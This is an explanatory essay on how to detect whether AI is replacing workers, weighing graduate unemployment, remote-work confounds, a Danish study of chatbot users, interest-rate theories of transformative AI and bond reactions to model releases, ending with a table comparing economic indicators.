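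Other evidence points to remote work as the cause, or at least casts doubt on AI. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found AI didn't explain rising unemployment among young graduates. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in jobs exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm from AI exposure. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to have exposed jobs.

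The unemployment rate for recent American graduates was 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026, according to New York Fed figures in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). That is far below what one would expect if firms could replace most junior office staff. The rate could still miss some of the harm, because it doesn't count graduates who settle for a job that doesn't need a degree as unemployed. The same source puts underemployment at 42%.

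Employment, unemployment and pay can even give conflicting evidence about the same occupations. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which uses a national household survey, found that the number of graduates in more exposed occupations rose and their hourly pay increased by about 2.6%, but unemployment among them also rose, by 0.55 percentage points. The number of workers fell among people under 30 and people without degrees.

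The effects of AI are especially hard to separate from those of remote work when looking for a drop-in remote worker, because such a system would replace the same people who can work from home. Researchers can't separate the two by measuring what AI could do in an occupation. They need to know which firms use it.

### Denmark's answer

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark about their use of AI chatbots. The workers came from 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and office clerks. Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the survey answers to official records of pay and hours.

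*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), an update to an earlier study, compares how pay and hours changed for people who took up chatbots and for similar people who didn't. If both groups' pay rises by 6%, the estimated effect is zero, even if the users earned more to begin with. The paper finds effects very close to zero on both pay and hours up to December 2024, and rules out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day.

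Chatbots did change people's work. Some users took on new tasks, such as checking AI output, and 85% said they spent the time they saved on other parts of the job.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found fewer young people in exposed jobs in Denmark, but firms that had adopted chatbots didn't account for the decline. Relative to earlier years, workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots hired as many beginners as those that didn't. This is probably the best evidence against blaming AI for the gap among young workers.

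But its data end in 2024, before AI agents could do much work by themselves. About 40% of workers in the comparison group had also used chatbots at work, even though their employers did nothing to encourage it. And if an agency with AI takes clients from one without it, the lost jobs appear at the firm that didn't adopt AI, so a comparison between firms could miss the effect or even get its direction wrong.

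### Why interest rates might move before growth

The real interest rate is what lenders earn after inflation. Governments sell inflation-protected bonds, and their prices show the real rate that investors will accept over the next 10 or 30 years. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that this rate should rise before AI speeds up growth.

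Someone who expects to be five times as rich in 20 years has little reason to save now and some reason to borrow. If most people expect this, there are many borrowers and few savers, and the real rate has to rise until enough people are willing to lend. The standard formula is:

*real interest rate = time preference + growth rate ÷ willingness to shift consumption over time*

Time preference is how much people prefer to have things sooner, even if they won't be richer later. People who want to live equally well every year are less willing to shift consumption between years, so expected growth raises the interest rate they require by more. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow and colleagues use 1% for time preference and 1 for willingness to shift consumption. Growth of 2% then gives a real interest rate of 3%, Nadella's 10% gives 11%, and Davidson's explosive growth of 30% gives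 31%.

These figures assume that faster growth starts at once and everybody knows it. Suppose instead that investors see a 50% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 10% in ten years. The same formula, extended to allow for uncertainty, gives a 30-year real rate of about 4.7%, compared with 8.3% if they were certain of the jump and 3% if they were certain it wouldn't happen. The uncertain rate is closer to 3% because savings are most useful if the boom never comes, so people keep saving for that possibility.

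Actual rates have been much lower. The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and around 2.5% in 2025. In March 2026, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates. In his and his co-authors' model, a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years would raise the 30-year rate by 6.5 percentage points. They interpret the low rates as a sign that investors think transformative AI is much less likely than that.

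The evidence offered for the theory comes from four countries, where higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. But inflation-linked bonds have existed for only a few decades, and none of those countries has grown at close to 10% a year in that time.

### Can bond prices be trusted on AI?

Investors could be wrong. Chow and colleagues answer that anyone who spotted the mistake could make a fortune by betting against government bonds, and estimate that at least $1 trillion is at stake. That should attract traders whose bets would correct the mistake. But the bet is risky even for someone who is right about AI. If long-term rates fell by one percentage point before they rose, a typical long-dated inflation-linked bond would gain about 20% in value, and a trader who had bet against it would lose about that much. Many traders would run out of money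 or give up before rates rose.

The gains from AI may also go to only a few people. Chow and colleagues reply that rates would still rise, because the wealthy influence them most and would expect to get richer. In a newer theoretical model, whose abstract is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe real rate instead falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. This can happen if the people who set the price of safe bonds don't own the AI, since they may expect to lose their income and want to save more.

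Unequal gains from AI could also push interest rates up. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the capital a household owns determines how much AI labour it will control later, so households will hold bonds only if bonds pay more.

Investment also pushes rates up, because companies that borrow to build data centres compete for savings, whether or not the data centres ever earn back their cost. So a construction boom could produce a false positive in the interest-rate test, much as it can in the growth test. Fear of extinction would raise rates too, because people who expect to die soon have little reason to save.

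In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) tracked long-term American interest rates around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Rates *fell*, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

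On the simplest theory, this would mean that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth, or think an extreme outcome less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also consider unequal gains, more saving by the rich and safer government debt as explanations, but say they can't distinguish between them with their data. Investors seem to react to AI news, but if nobody knows which way rates should move, low rates are weak evidence that AGI is far off.

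Interest rates could show substitution before growth arrives, but like the growth test, they depend on AGI causing a lot of growth. If weak links held growth to 4%, the formula would give a real rate of only 5%, even if every office used AGI.

### Comparing the indicators

| Indicator | How soon it could react | What could mislead | How directly it measures replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | After wide adoption | Data-centre building, oil prices, revisions | Indirectly |
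| Labour productivity | After wide adoption | Volatility, changes in the mix of jobs | Indirectly, since it also rises when AI helps workers |
| Hiring in exposed jobs | Within months of firms using AI | Remote work, education, weak demand | Directly |
| Pay in exposed jobs | Later than hiring, since employers rarely cut pay | Changes in who holds the jobs | Directly, if it falls towards AI's cost |
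| Labour's share of income | After AI has replaced a lot of work | Older trends, cheaper machines | Directly, but only for the whole economy |
| Long-term real interest rates | Possibly years before growth | Saving, borrowing, fear of disaster | Very indirectly |

Hiring is the most useful early sign, because payroll records arrive monthly and can show a change in a single occupation. Accountants make up about 1% of American workers, so AI could replace nearly all of them without much effect on GDP, but the change would be obvious in payroll records. Freelance work may react even faster, because clients can stop buying it without dismissing anyone. Writers on one online platform were earning 5.2% less four months after ChatGPT came out, according to a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

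To show that AI was replacing workers, researchers would have to check how much work gets done as well as how many jobs are lost, because a slump also cuts jobs. If accounting firms prepared as many tax returns as before with half the staff, and pay was falling too, it would be hard to think of a better explanation than AI.

The ages of the people affected also matter. A drop-in remote worker should be able to replace a 45-year-old analyst, who earns more, as well as a new graduate. But employment of experienced people in exposed jobs has kept growing. This is better evidence against the existence of such a system than world growth of 3%, because it comes from the jobs the system would take. Like all labour-market evidence, though, it covers only systems that firms have had time to use. The payroll data end in June 2026, so they can't show what a model released that autumn can do.
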